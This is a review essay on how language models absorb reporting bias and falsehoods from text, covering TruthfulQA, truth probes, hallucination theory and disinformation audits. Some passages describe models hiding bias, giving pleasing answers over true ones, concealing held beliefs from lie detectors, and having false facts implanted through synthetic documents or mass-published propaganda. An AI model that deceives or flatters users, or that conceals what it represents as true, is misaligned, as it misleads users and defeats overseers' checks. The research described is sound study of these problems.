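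Writers put a colour word before 5.6% of mentions of the single-colour objects, 9.7% of mentions of objects with a few colours, and 20.3% of mentions of the rest. This is what we would expect from reporting bias, since a reader learns little from being told that a carrot is orange.

The language models did no better than counting words in books. Choosing the colour that most often came before an object's name gave the right answer for 43.9% of the single-colour objects, while the best versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 40.4% and 42.9%. The models' colour predictions also matched the skewed pattern in text more closely than they matched people's ratings. Models that had also learned from pictures did better but still showed the bias.

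A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the test on much larger models. They asked each model to complete a statement about the colour that "most" of the objects are known to have. In some runs they put five worked examples first.

| Method | Single-colour objects right, no examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from books | 43.9% | – |
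| GPT-3, smallest version | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM (Google), 8 billion parameters | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 53.0% | 80.8% |

With five examples, the smaller PaLM model's predictions for all 521 objects correlated more strongly with the counts from books (0.62) than with people's ratings (0.53). The largest model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.66) than with the book counts (0.60). When Liu and colleagues looked at ten of the largest model's errors on single-colour objects, only one was a clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others came from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

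So a system trained only on text can overcome a good deal of reporting bias, and the earlier failures did not reflect a general limit. It is less clear how the larger models do this. They may estimate something like reporting rates, or they may have learned that "most" rarely comes before an unusual colour. The large gain from five examples also suggests that some errors came from an unclear task, since the examples show that the question is about typical objects, not what an author would probably write next.

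### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Events are harder than colours because people, actions and things can be combined in so many ways. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences that used the same words in a different order. In some pairs, one sentence nearly always described an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher" compared with "The teacher bought the laptop". In others, both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny.

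The models gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs, but gave the likely event a higher probability than the unlikely one in only 74% to 84%. People's ratings were higher for the more plausible sentence in 100% of the possible-impossible pairs and 95% of the likely-unlikely pairs. Larger models did better on the likely-unlikely pairs, but even one with 30 billion parameters did worse than people.

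Reporting bias could produce such a gap. Laptops never buy teachers, so writers have no such events to report. But they are more likely to mention a boy who tutors his nanny than an ordinary tutoring session. The pairs with an unlikely event were also harder to judge. People's plausibility ratings for the two sentences differed by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 when one event was impossible, and by only 0.38 when it was unlikely. Kauf and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap comes from reporting bias.

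More recent tests have had mixed results. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases, such as baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). On average, versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3 assigned lower probability to each category than to the one before it. A program that relied on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories, so the neural networks must be using more than the frequency of particular phrases.

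Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found a case where this ability fails. They paired impossible sentences that fit the topic with possible ones that seemed out of place. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from "the brake" or from "the explorer". Only an explorer could write the ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, all 35 base models they tested in English gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Making a model larger or training it longer did not raise its accuracy above chance. The test was narrow, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and in every impossible sentence a lifeless thing did something only a living thing can do.

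A model can score low on this test even if it has the information. A base model learns to predict which words writers use, and writers mostly stay on topic, so the probability it gives a sentence depends on both how plausible the event is and how well the words go together. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tried to separate the two by looking inside the models. They took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero*, one describing a probable event and the other an impossible one, and averaged the difference in internal activity across the pairs. This gave a direction they could use to sort new pairs, and they did the same for the other categories.

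In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences as well as the sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better. They also did better on deliberately misleading pairs, including some from the same collection as the parking-ticket sentences. Lepori and colleagues also report early evidence that changing a model's activity along these directions changes what it writes. A model can therefore represent that an event is impossible and still give a sentence describing it a fairly high probability.

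These studies tested base models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. The results show what pretraining produces, but they provide little evidence of how well a current assistant would do if a user asked it directly whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

### What captions leave out

Colour may be an unusually easy case. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images paired with captions. They point out that black shoes and a black horse share a visible feature, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. Scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" share no such feature.

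People writing captions leave out more than colours. Someone at a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in the picture. Kamath and colleagues estimate that in LAION, a web collection with about two billion captions, 0.1% of captions describe where things are in relation to one another, about 0.2% describe what comes before or after the scene, 0.1% mention something absent, and 1.7% give a count that matches the picture. By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%.

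On tests of these four skills, open models scored an average of 54 percentage points below people, unless their developers had trained them on data that called for the skills. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Changing the instructions for caption writers helped much more. For the same pictures, captions written to the instructions from two newer datasets contained two to three times as many counts and descriptions of position as captions written to the instructions from an older one. Further training on captions written to more specific instructions improved the models.

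These results are consistent with the finding about colour. A larger model can make better use of rare or indirect evidence, but more text from the same writers omits the same things. Developers can deliberately collect the missing descriptions, so the poor scores of these models, some of them several years old, don't show that newer ones will do poorly.

### Diseases and groups of people

Reporting bias is more serious when the text is about which people get ill. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how often diseases appear near words for different groups in a large body of text, how strongly models associate the same diseases and groups, and how common the diseases are in the population.

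Chen and colleagues counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, 825 gigabytes of mostly English writing that several open models learned from. They then gave models sentences stating, for example, that patients with a disease "are usually" from a certain group, and ranked the groups by the models' scores. The models' associations followed the text, whatever the model's size or design. They differed substantially from official US figures, which were available for 15 of the diseases.

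The size of the mismatch is uncertain because of two features of the method. The program could not reliably distinguish "white" as a racial group from "white" in "white blood cells". And the sentence about who patients "usually" are tests which group has the most patients, which depends on the group's size as well as the disease's prevalence. Suppose that 5% of a group of 200 million people have a disease, and 10% of a group of 40 million. The smaller group has twice the prevalence, but the larger one has 10 million patients and the smaller only 4 million. An accurate model should therefore put the larger group first, but a ranking by prevalence would count this as a mistake.

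Later studies avoid the second problem by having models invent patients and comparing them with real ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models this way. Men made up 79.2% of the patients with high blood pressure that Baidu's Ernie model generated, compared with 42.4% in national data.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) applied the idea to mental health, using 28,800 simulated responses from four models. The models rarely produced a clinically impossible patient, but the patients as a group did not resemble any real population. Kauf and colleagues found a similar pattern with events. A doctor who reads one invented case cannot notice the problem, because each case is believable and only the proportions are wrong.

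The patients' demographic characteristics accounted for 70.3 percentage points of the variation in average results, and the choice of model for only 1.5. If the four models have similar skews, they may have picked them up from similar text, though the comparison cannot rule out post-training as the source.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found a stable skew in psychiatric cases and attributed it to stereotypes in the training text, not to real differences in how common the conditions are. This is plausible but hard to check, because the companies behind the commercial models do not publish their training data. The paper also cites evidence that models produce patterns more extreme than the real ones. Reporting bias alone can explain this if the text is already more extreme than life, but the way software picks words can add to it. If 60% of the written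 cases of an illness involve women and the software always picks the most likely word, all the generated patients will be women.

### The nurse in a dress

Some associations would remain even if a model corrected perfectly for reporting bias. Resnik gives three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States today:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Most nurses wear blue on the job.
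- At formal events, most nurses wear a dress.

The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and nobody objects to using it to guess who in a hospital is a nurse. The third also happens to be true, but in many situations people consider it wrong to act on it, for example by assuming that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that language models have no basis for distinguishing the three, since all are patterns that help predict text.

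This seems too strong, because text does treat the three differently. Writers often specify that a nurse is male because male nurses are less common. They hardly ever mention nurses whose job has nothing to do with healthcare. They also argue about when it is unfair to judge people by their sex, but nobody argues about this for blue uniforms. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked. He argues more convincingly that a model that describes it well may still not apply it in other output, such as when recommending one of two job applicants.

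The direction of the skew can depend on what a program counts. Counting the phrases "male nurse" and "female nurse" would probably exaggerate how many nurses are men. Pronouns should be a better guide, because a writer who refers to a particular nurse usually has to choose between "he" and "she", even when the nurse's sex isn't worth mentioning.

Resnik doubts that post-training can remove harmful associations. The people who rate a model's responses see only the responses, so their ratings can teach it to avoid offensive statements without changing the associations behind them. The raters' own biases may also replace those of the original writers. Resnik cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who studied models whose developers had already tried to reduce bias. When asked directly about African Americans, the models could produce favourable words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but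 they still showed prejudice against speakers of African American dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback taught the models to superficially conceal racism.

That is good evidence that post-training hid the pattern in those models, at least in part, but it does not show that all post-training must do so. Resnik also cites an experiment in which models trained to write malicious code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including marriage. Resnik takes this as a sign that people can predict little about the effects of further training. But if narrow training can spread bad behaviour that widely, the right training might spread good behaviour too.

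Removing the association completely would also cause problems. A model with no information about the sex of nurses could not answer questions about how many are women, or help a hospital that wanted to recruit more men. Resnik objects to using that information in decisions where it should play no part. Researchers can test for this by giving a model pairs of cases that differ only in a person's sex or dialect and checking whether its decisions change.

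## When writers are wrong

Reporting bias can give a reader a false picture even when every statement in the text is true. Training text also contains many false statements, and a model's training score improves when it predicts those too.

Writers' mistakes mislead a language model more when many writers make the same one. Suppose 40% of writers answer a question correctly. If the other 60% are split equally among 20 different mistakes, each mistake makes up only 3% of the answers, and the correct answer is still easily the most likely. If they all share one misconception, it makes up 60% of the answers, and a model trained on these answers that always picks the most likely one will repeat the misconception.

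Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the text a model was trained on. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer to 1,241 × 123, which was 14,812. The right answer is 152,643, and there is no popular belief that it is 14,812. GPT-3 had just not learned to multiply reliably. A better model of text should make fewer mistakes like this one, but it should produce more imitative falsehoods, because it is better at predicting what people write. (Models also invent rare facts, which can happen even if the training text has no errors.)

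### The TruthfulQA test

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. An imitative falsehood can therefore come from text whose writer never believed it.

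An answer counted as true if it made no false claims, so "No comment" always counted as true. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. They compared the models with one person, who answered 250 of the questions and could use the internet.

| | Best model (GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthful answers) | Person |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
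| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you can't see anything, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The design of the test could have produced this trend in several ways. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437 questions it was bound to do badly on. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. But GPT-Neo/J, which they didn't use to filter questions, showed the same trend. Small models might also have scored well by being vague, as in the mirror example. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse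 when choosing between ready-made answers, although no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

The best evidence comes from control questions, which Lin and colleagues made by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores. So the form of the questions was not the main problem, and popular misconceptions are the most natural explanation.

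### What changed the trend

Lin and colleagues thought that making GPT-3 five times larger would probably not improve its TruthfulQA score dramatically, and that training models to do something other than imitate text was more promising. Later models improved a lot. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, and the most capable models now often scored highest.

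They attribute much of the improvement to post-training. Base models scored well below post-trained models of the same general ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fits this explanation. Post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, but the base model did just as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to have added much knowledge. It made the model more likely to give the true answer instead of the one people often write.

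Post-training does not always make a model more truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25% in the models it tested. Most of the loss came from the first step, in which the models learned to imitate sample responses. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed information it had been shown, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The figure fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training on human ratings. When the researchers used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, they found that the beliefs had not lost as much accuracy. The training had mainly made the model less likely to report them. The effect of post-training on truthfulness depends on what the raters reward, and people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one.

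Post-training also can't fully explain the improvement, because newer base models do better as they get larger. This counts against the simple theory that a better model of text must repeat more misconceptions. One possible reason is that larger models are better at working out which kind of writer would be answering. Another is that the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. The creators also say the trend is unclear when base models have to write their own answers without examples.

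These scores need to be interpreted with care. Among the open models listed in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2-72B Instruct scores highest, at 67.0%. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that got 68.9% on the two-answer version without seeing the questions, using only six features of style, such as length, hedging and whether the answer starts with "No". A quarter of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, because many of the questions invite a "yes" that would be wrong. A score in the high sixties on this version is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell truth from popular error, though the result doesn't show that language models use the same shortcut. When the researchers removed the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of 790, the classifier's score fell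 to 52.2%, while the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same.

### Predicting many kinds of writer

A model of text has to predict both doctors and people who sell miracle cures. To do this well, it should estimate from the context which kind of writer it is dealing with:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid k, \text{context})$$

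A model's prediction can depend on which kind of writer the context suggests. Suppose 80% of superstitious writers say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and 5% of careful writers do. If the context makes both kinds equally likely, the model should give that answer a probability of 42.5%. If a preface about accurate answers makes a careful writer 95% likely, the probability drops to 8.75%, even though the model has learned nothing new about mirrors. This may partly explain why a prompt encouraging truthful answers improved GPT-3's score.

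Representing which claims are true may be more efficient for a model than storing a separate list of claims for each kind of writer. Accurate writers agree with one another because they describe the same world, and their statements must also be consistent. If a woman was born in 1900 and died in 1950, an accurate obituary will not describe her eightieth birthday. Mistaken writers have no such common reference, so their errors vary. A single representation of the facts therefore helps the model predict what a very large number of careful writers will say and recognise when a writer is careless.

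Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue more generally that a system trained for some other goal may track the truth because doing so helps it reach that goal. They use this to answer Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms in a bare language model cannot be sensitive to truth. Finding out whether a given model does track the truth then requires experiments.

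Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small world in which tracking truth pays. Each training sequence contains two claims, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both claims are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that sees a wrong first claim can lower its confidence in the standard answer to the second. If there are very many possible answers, then knowing whether the sequence is truthful reduces the surprise at the second answer by

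$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho) \log_2 (1-\rho)$$

The uncertainty about whether a sequence is true is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a small network learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500 steps, a linear probe could suddenly separate the two, and at about the same time the network became less confident after a false claim.

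When Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, the correct ending to a new sentence was about 4.6 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true from false tended to make the correct ending more likely, even after false sentences.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike was called off contains a "false" event.

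In the small world, the true answer for a given subject is, by definition, the one that appears most often. A network that learns this definition can detect when a writer departs from the majority, but not when nearly everybody makes the same mistake. A popular misconception can also appear in otherwise reliable articles, where the surrounding text makes it look true.

### The search for a truth direction

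If models represent truth, a probe might be able to find it. In early 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and reported good accuracy on subjects the probes had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model and got similar results, including 81% to 83% accuracy on statements of scientific fact. When they negated those statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Training the probes on both the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

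They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as probabilities of truth should. The resulting probes met this condition almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence was negated, and a probe that does this meets the condition just as well.

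Levinstein and Herrmann think better training data would fix some of these failures but not the underlying problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and nearly all of those are also widely believed, easy to check and found in textbooks. A probe that detects whether a statement is both true and commonly believed would therefore pass the same tests as a probe that detects truth. It could even do better if some of the labels reflected popular mistakes.

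They also argue that to count as the model's own belief, a representation must guide what the model does as well as carry information. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, addressed some of these objections with simpler statements and larger models. They took the average internal activity for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones, which gives a direction θ:

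$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

A probe then measures how far a new statement lies along θ. This worked on subjects far from the training examples, as did other methods in the paper. In the Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Garg later found that a predictor using only the wording of the statements, trained and tested the same way, was 49% accurate, so the wording does not explain the result.

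Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to separate truth from likely text. The 70-billion-parameter model gives France as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability under the model was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some of these statements. The models therefore represented something relevant to truth besides how likely the words were.

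Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models used this information. They asked a model to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and shifted its internal activity along θ. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for shifting labels from false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. This partly answers the objection about the uncle. But a direction learned only from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well. They also accept that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial statements.

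### Newer tests of truth probes

Later work found that the truth direction is real but less general than the first results suggested. According to Garg, for example, probes trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the larger one. The 7% score means the probe nearly always gave the wrong answer, as it would if it had learned to detect whether the first number was bigger.

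In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost always wrong about negated ones, while in the middle layers they worked on both. Studies that looked at a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions, which may explain part of the earlier disagreement. The probes became less reliable when a model had to count several cities or work through a sum to judge a statement. Telling the model to assess whether the statement was correct also changed the truth direction, and sometimes made a probe work on more tasks.

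*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes became less accurate as researchers reworded statements to look less like text the models had probably seen. This happened in every model family tested, even for questions the model could answer correctly.

The most relevant test of what text teaches a model is one where the writer is wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods, particularly when right and wrong answers came from the same role. A probe that seems to track truth may partly track what the current speaker would accept, which is more useful for predicting text.

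*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on everything, so a more general direction exists. Base models represented lies told to please the user and other falsehoods more similarly than chat models did, which suggests that post-training had made the two representations less alike.

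Such probes may also be unreliable for catching a model that states something it represents as false. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, confirmed those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, and then tested four detectors. Those that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

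Another approach uses only a model's responses, not its internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) estimated a single degree of belief from a model's responses and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. In highly capable models, the predictions were good enough that they consider "belief" a useful description. A belief in this sense can still be false, and may come from the same misconceptions that people hold.

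### Facts that researchers made up

It is hard to tell from finished models how false text becomes a false belief, because nobody knows exactly what text each model was trained on. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, controlled the text themselves. For each of 24 false facts, they had a model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. In most experiments, they trained each model on one false fact.

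The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Too recent for the original training text to contradict | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Conceivable, but contradicted by the original text | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Technical and subtly wrong | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
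| Against basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with stating the fact persuasively in the model's instructions and with editing the parts of the network that store particular associations.

The researchers first measured generality, which is whether a model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the trained model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The false temperature affected all three answers. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Training on documents and stating the fact in the instructions both produced such effects,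 but editing the network mostly failed to.

The difference between giving a model a false fact in its instructions and training it on documents appeared in the tests of robustness. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the false fact, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only read the fact in their instructions often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to convince the second model.

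The exception was false facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The researchers also trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the false facts, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to it. It sometimes noted that 350 °F is the usual advice but still settled on 450 °F.

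These percentages cover only the responses that another model judged to agree with either the true or the false version. The researchers left out ambiguous responses.

Slocum and colleagues tested the models' internal representations with truth probes trained on general knowledge. Except for the most absurd claims, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But the probes did the same for models that had only been given the false claim in their instructions, and those models dropped it under pressure. This supports the suspicion that ordinary truth probes partly measure what is true in the current context.

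In a stricter test, the researchers trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then added 20 true or false topics on which they had not trained it. To see whether any single direction separated truth from falsehood on all 60 topics, they repeatedly trained a probe on 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all of those too recent for the original training text and three of the five conceivable ones from before then. By this measure, the model represented the most plausible falsehoods just like real knowledge. Catching a false fact did not show that the model represented it as false, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which could have let the probe identify it.

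### How a model weighs text against text

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the best predictor of how well training instilled a false version of a fact was the probability the model gave that version beforehand. This accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Earlier text acts like a prior in Bayes' rule, which new text has to overcome.

But a careful reader would have weighed the new text differently. Suppose a reader thinks the odds against a claim are a million to one, and each supporting document doubles the odds in the claim's favour. If the documents are independent, 20 make the claim about as likely as not, and 40,000 settle the matter. If they all come from one source, like the travel sites that copied one guidebook, they are worth little more than one document. The trained models behaved more like a reader who had missed the common source, although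 the most absurd facts resisted repetition.

Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent quality of the sources by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, fictional, or missing altogether. Surprisingly, none of these changes affected how firmly the model adopted the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. It mattered more that the documents clearly supported the false fact and were consistent with one another.

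This does not mean that models ignore credibility in general, because all the new documents agreed and the training never required a choice between a good source and a bad one. In ordinary pretraining, a medical journal and a miracle-cure site contradict each other, and a model can learn which one other texts support. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to give more weight to reliable-looking sources. Their own, narrower result is that when the text on a subject is consistent and nothing strongly contradicts it, a model can absorb it as knowledge, whoever appears to have written it.

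### False text published at scale

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant partly for search engines and the programs that collect text for language models.

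NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It tested ten major chatbots on 15 of the false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the 450 responses and debunked them in nearly half. In 56 responses, they linked to the network's articles.

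Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the size of the problem later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of 416 responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. These references mostly appeared in responses on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They attribute the problem mainly to a lack of good sources, not to a successful effort to change what models learn.

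The two figures measure different things. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network was promoting, and many of its prompts pushed towards the false answer, so its figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get one. The second study was small and covered fewer chatbots, so it can't rule out worse results elsewhere. Both studies tested systems from 2025.

Neither study shows how the claims reached the chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and one that links to a recent article has probably just retrieved it. Retrieval doesn't require any change to the model's parameters, and the operator can prevent it by excluding the site from searches. If a model has learned a claim in training, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, excluding the site will not remove it. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare models trained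 with and without the network's articles, with web search switched off.

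## When a fact is rare or was never written down

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Plausible false statements like these, when produced by a model, are called hallucinations. False statements in the training text are an unlikely explanation, because there is no popular misconception about Kalai's birthday that DeepSeek-V3 could have copied.

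A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like the comparison systematic and facts like birthdays arbitrary. They prove that a base model that predicts text well will get some arbitrary facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true, and they estimate how often this will happen.

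### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. How likely is the next statement from the same sources to be about somebody new?

Take any one of the 1,000 statements and check whether the same person appears in the other 999. For 200 of the statements, the answer is no. A statement is therefore about somebody missing from the others 20% of the time, and the 1,001st statement should be about somebody missing from the first 1,000 about as often. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

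$$\text{share of new statements about unseen people} \approx \frac{\text{number of people seen exactly once}}{\text{number of statements}}$$

The estimate assumes that old and new statements come independently from the same sources, but it does not require knowing how many people there are.

The number of people who appear only once in the text just helps estimate how many people the text leaves out. A model that memorized all 200 of their birthdays would still have no information about the people who never appear.

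Kalai and Vempala's other examples of arbitrary facts include the minutes of public meetings and posts about what somebody had for lunch. If half of the lunch posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. More text may not solve the problem, because in many large collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

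### Why good prediction leads to guessing

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.

In the birthday example, about 20% of new statements are about people who are not in the training text, so a calibrated base model gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in that text. The model has no information about which of these are correct, and for each person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. About 20% of the birthday statements the model generates will therefore be false.

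A model could avoid these errors by repeating only statements it has seen, but it would then give every new birthday a probability of zero, and a single new birthday would make its cross-entropy infinite. The training score therefore rewards a model for giving some probability to statements it hasn't seen.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not fix this, because a calibrated model produces that phrase about as often as writers do. People rarely write about a birthday they don't know, and obituary writers usually know the person's birthday.

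Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a precise version for a model that answers questions. Suppose the training data has N examples, and a share s of them are answers to questions that the data answers only once. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

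Here err is how often the model gives a false answer, and δ measures how badly calibrated it is. The third term allows for chance variation in the examples the data contains. If s is 20% and there are only 1,000 examples, that term is larger than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a billion examples it is about 0.005, and a perfectly calibrated model must give false answers at least 19% of the time.

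### Generating statements and recognising valid ones

Kalai and colleagues derive this result from a more general one, which compares generating statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that can't tell valid statements from errors will also generate errors. The comparison uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in them.
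- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test statements come from true text and half come at random from E. A statement counts as judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ is the difference between how often the model generates statements above that threshold and how often true text contains them.

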